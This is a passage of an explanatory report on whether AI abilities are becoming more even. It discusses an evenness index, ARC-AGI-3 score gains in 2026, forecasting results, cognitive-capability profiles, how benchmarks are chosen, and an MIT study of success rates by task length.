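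The newer model is more even because its puzzle score rose by 1.49 standard deviations and its mathematics score by only 0.30. But the mathematics score had little room to rise, because the highest possible $z$ on that test is 2.50. The highest on the puzzles is 1.57, so any model with full marks on both tests would have an index of 0.47, no matter how uneven its abilities were beyond what the tests can measure.

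A third task could reverse the trend. Suppose both models also took a test of lasting memory and scored −3, the lowest score allowed by the cap that Morris and colleagues use as an example. The index would then rise from 2.05 for the older model to 2.19 for the newer one, because the newer model's other scores are further from its memory score. The cap can also hide unevenness at the top. A model more than three standard deviations above people at every task has an index of zero, even if it is barely past that point at some tasks and far past it at others.

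Morris and colleagues suggest that companies calculate the index during training to learn which methods make a model's abilities more even. Training on automatically checked answers might make them less even, for example by improving a few skills much more than the rest.

### Gaps that closed within months

ARC-AGI-3, the test of unfamiliar environments, is the clearest recent case of a weakness that disappeared quickly. People can solve all of its environments, but the best models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026. The table shows later scores with the standard setup.

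| Model | Month (2026) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% |

The July scores come from The Decoder, and the September score comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Mowshowitz reported both November scores, including GPT-6.2 Astra's in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

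ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI. It had tested about 500 members of the public, and its human baseline was the median number of actions among those who finished each level. With software adapted to OpenAI's models, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize noticed that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, which may be why scores rose so abruptly.

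The Decoder explains that part of the original weakness came from the test's setup, which discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a run with software that kept the reasoning, in which GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game where no leading model had got past the first. The model hadn't changed, so a gap like this can close without any progress in the model's own abilities. But scores also rose with the standard setup, which better software for one company's models can't explain.

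Forecasting is a second case, and a more surprising one because it depends heavily on judgement. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports that the professionals led by only 0.26 points per question from May to August 2026, a statistical tie. In spring 2025, they had led by 20 points. Forecasts do have an advantage over business strategies, because events settle every question fairly soon.

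Weaknesses can also come back. Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what a user wants, a problem he had thought models no longer had. He bases this on users' reactions, most of them negative, rather than on a controlled test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had more work to do to make the new models pleasant to work with.

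### Planning in the August 2026 profiles

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) gives a less encouraging picture. The researchers tested six models from Google and OpenAI on 19,535 questions from existing benchmarks. Two AI models, one of them among the six, rated how much each question demanded of various mental abilities, from 0 to 5. The researchers merged abilities that questions usually required together, which left eight. They then estimated each model's abilities from which questions it got right.

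| Ability | Estimated level (average of six models) | Correct answers on questions that require it |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 5.59 | 59.0% |
| Social understanding | 4.08 | 65.2% |
| Language | 4.02 | 58.8% |
| Combining and controlling information | 3.70 | 58.8% |
| Memory for events | 3.23 | 56.0% |
| Planning and simulating actions | 1.99 | 57.3% |
| Instrumental reasoning | 1.22 | 56.8% |
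| Object permanence | 0.29 | 45.8% |

Levels are on a logarithmic scale. Planning was among the three weakest abilities, along with instrumental reasoning (how to use actions and objects to reach a goal) and object permanence (understanding that things still exist when out of sight). All six models were strong and weak in much the same abilities, although they came from two different companies. The weakness in planning matters for employers because the 410 workers whom Prunty and colleagues surveyed ranked planning among the most important abilities for almost every kind of work.

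But planning also improved a great deal in the strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reached 4.25 while the next best model reached 2.37. Instrumental reasoning and object permanence stayed among Gemini 3.1 Pro's weakest abilities.

The table also shows how much these levels depend on the statistical model. The six AI models correctly answered 57.3% of the questions that require planning and 58.8% of those that require language. Because nearly every question requires both, the raw scores can't separate the two abilities, and the estimates rely on how demanding the AI raters judged each question to be. Prunty and colleagues also warn that a level-4 demand on one ability need not be as hard as a level-4 demand on another. Comparing two models' planning is therefore safer than comparing planning with language. The six included small and old models such as GPT-4o mini, and none of the leading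 models of autumn 2026, so the profiles are only weak evidence that planning is still a major weakness.

### Tests chosen because AI fails them

New tests can make AI abilities look permanently uneven. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says the ARC-AGI tasks "remain hard for AI systems, yet easy for humans." At least two people without special training solved each task in the second version. ARC Prize says it designed the series to measure the remaining gap between AI and general intelligence, so it makes a harder test as AI advances.

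In a hypothetical example, one generation of models fails at 400 of 1,000 tasks that almost everyone can do, the next fails at 100, and the next at 20. Each time, researchers build a new test from 20 tasks that the latest models fail. Those models score 0% on each new test, even though the share of all 1,000 tasks that models fail has fallen from 40% to 2%. A low score on a new test proves that a gap exists but doesn't show how much of human ability the gap covers.

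How long each test lasts is more informative. The first ARC test lasted about five years, from when François Chollet published it in 2019 until OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% in December 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. The second lasted about 16 months, from its release in March 2025 until GPT-5.6 scored above 90% by July 2026, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. The third lasted about six months before Astra reached 62.7%. These periods end at different scores, so they are only roughly comparable. The Algorithmic Bridge expects a fourth version in early 2027.

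The same choice of tests can also exaggerate how fast gaps close. A model fails some questions by bad luck, and the same model would get a few of them right on a second attempt. Well-known tests also attract a lot of work. The ARC Prize competition drew 1,455 teams in 2025, while there is no prize for handling Georgetown's finance websites. How quickly well-known weaknesses disappear is therefore a poor guide to how long obscure ones will last.

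A fairer measure would test successive models on the same large sample of ordinary tasks, chosen without regard to whether AI fails at them.

### Surges or a broad rise

The closest thing to such a sample comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI progress comes in sudden surges on narrow groups of tasks or as a gradual rise across many. They took 6,648 tasks from the US government's database of occupations and collected more than 60,000 ratings of answers by 41 models from people with experience of the work. Overall, the raters judged 60% of the answers good enough to use without edits, and 27% better than an average worker's.

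Mertens and colleagues estimated how the chance of success depends on the time $T$ that a person needs for the task:

$$P(T)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha+\beta\log_{10}T)}}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the overall level and $\beta$ the slope. If the slope is steep, a slightly better model succeeds at tasks of a length that its predecessor nearly always failed. If it is shallow, success rises a little at every length. Mertens and colleagues found a $\beta$ of −0.27, so success falls by only about seven percentage points when a task is ten times as long. The slope in METR's data was four times as steep, at −1.08. Errors in the workers' time estimates could explain the difference only if the estimates were typically off by a factor of 5.5. Mertens and colleagues think the difference is due more to the kind of work, since METR mostly used research and programming tasks with definite answers.

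Newer models improved by about the same amount on tasks of every length. Success on tasks of an hour and a half rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If this pace continues, success rates on most such tasks will reach 88 to 97% by 2030, though the researchers call that a particularly fast scenario.

Whether a broad improvement makes AI abilities more even depends on the measure. The estimates start at 67% success for tasks of about six minutes and 44% for tasks of about five days, a gap of 23 percentage points. If both improved equally on the logistic scale until the longer tasks reached 88%, the shorter ones would reach 95%. AI would then be more even in its success rates, with a gap of only seven points. But models would fail 2.4 times as often on the long tasks as on the short ones, up from 1.7 times, so an employer concerned about failures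 would find AI less even than before.

The study is good evidence against the strongest form of Toner's first reason, because models improved steadily at work that mostly could not have been graded by a program. It provides little evidence about her other three reasons, because the researchers put all the necessary information in the prompt, left out purely physical work and did not have anyone try to mislead the models. They also used GPT-4 to select tasks on which AI would save at least 10% of a worker's time. This selection, the reverse of ARC Prize's, probably makes AI look more even than it is across all work. In Murray's *How will AI automation hit*, Mertens warns against reading the success rates as the share of work that companies could automate today.

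AI can also improve suddenly at particular tasks during a broad rise. If AI learns each of 1,000 tasks overnight but on different dates, its average across all of them rises smoothly. Only five of the 41 models attempted each version of a task, so the study is much better at tracking groups of tasks over time than single tasks. ARC-AGI-3 shows how fast one skill can change. Workers whose jobs depend on a single skill could therefore face a sudden change even if AI's average performance across the economy rises gradually.
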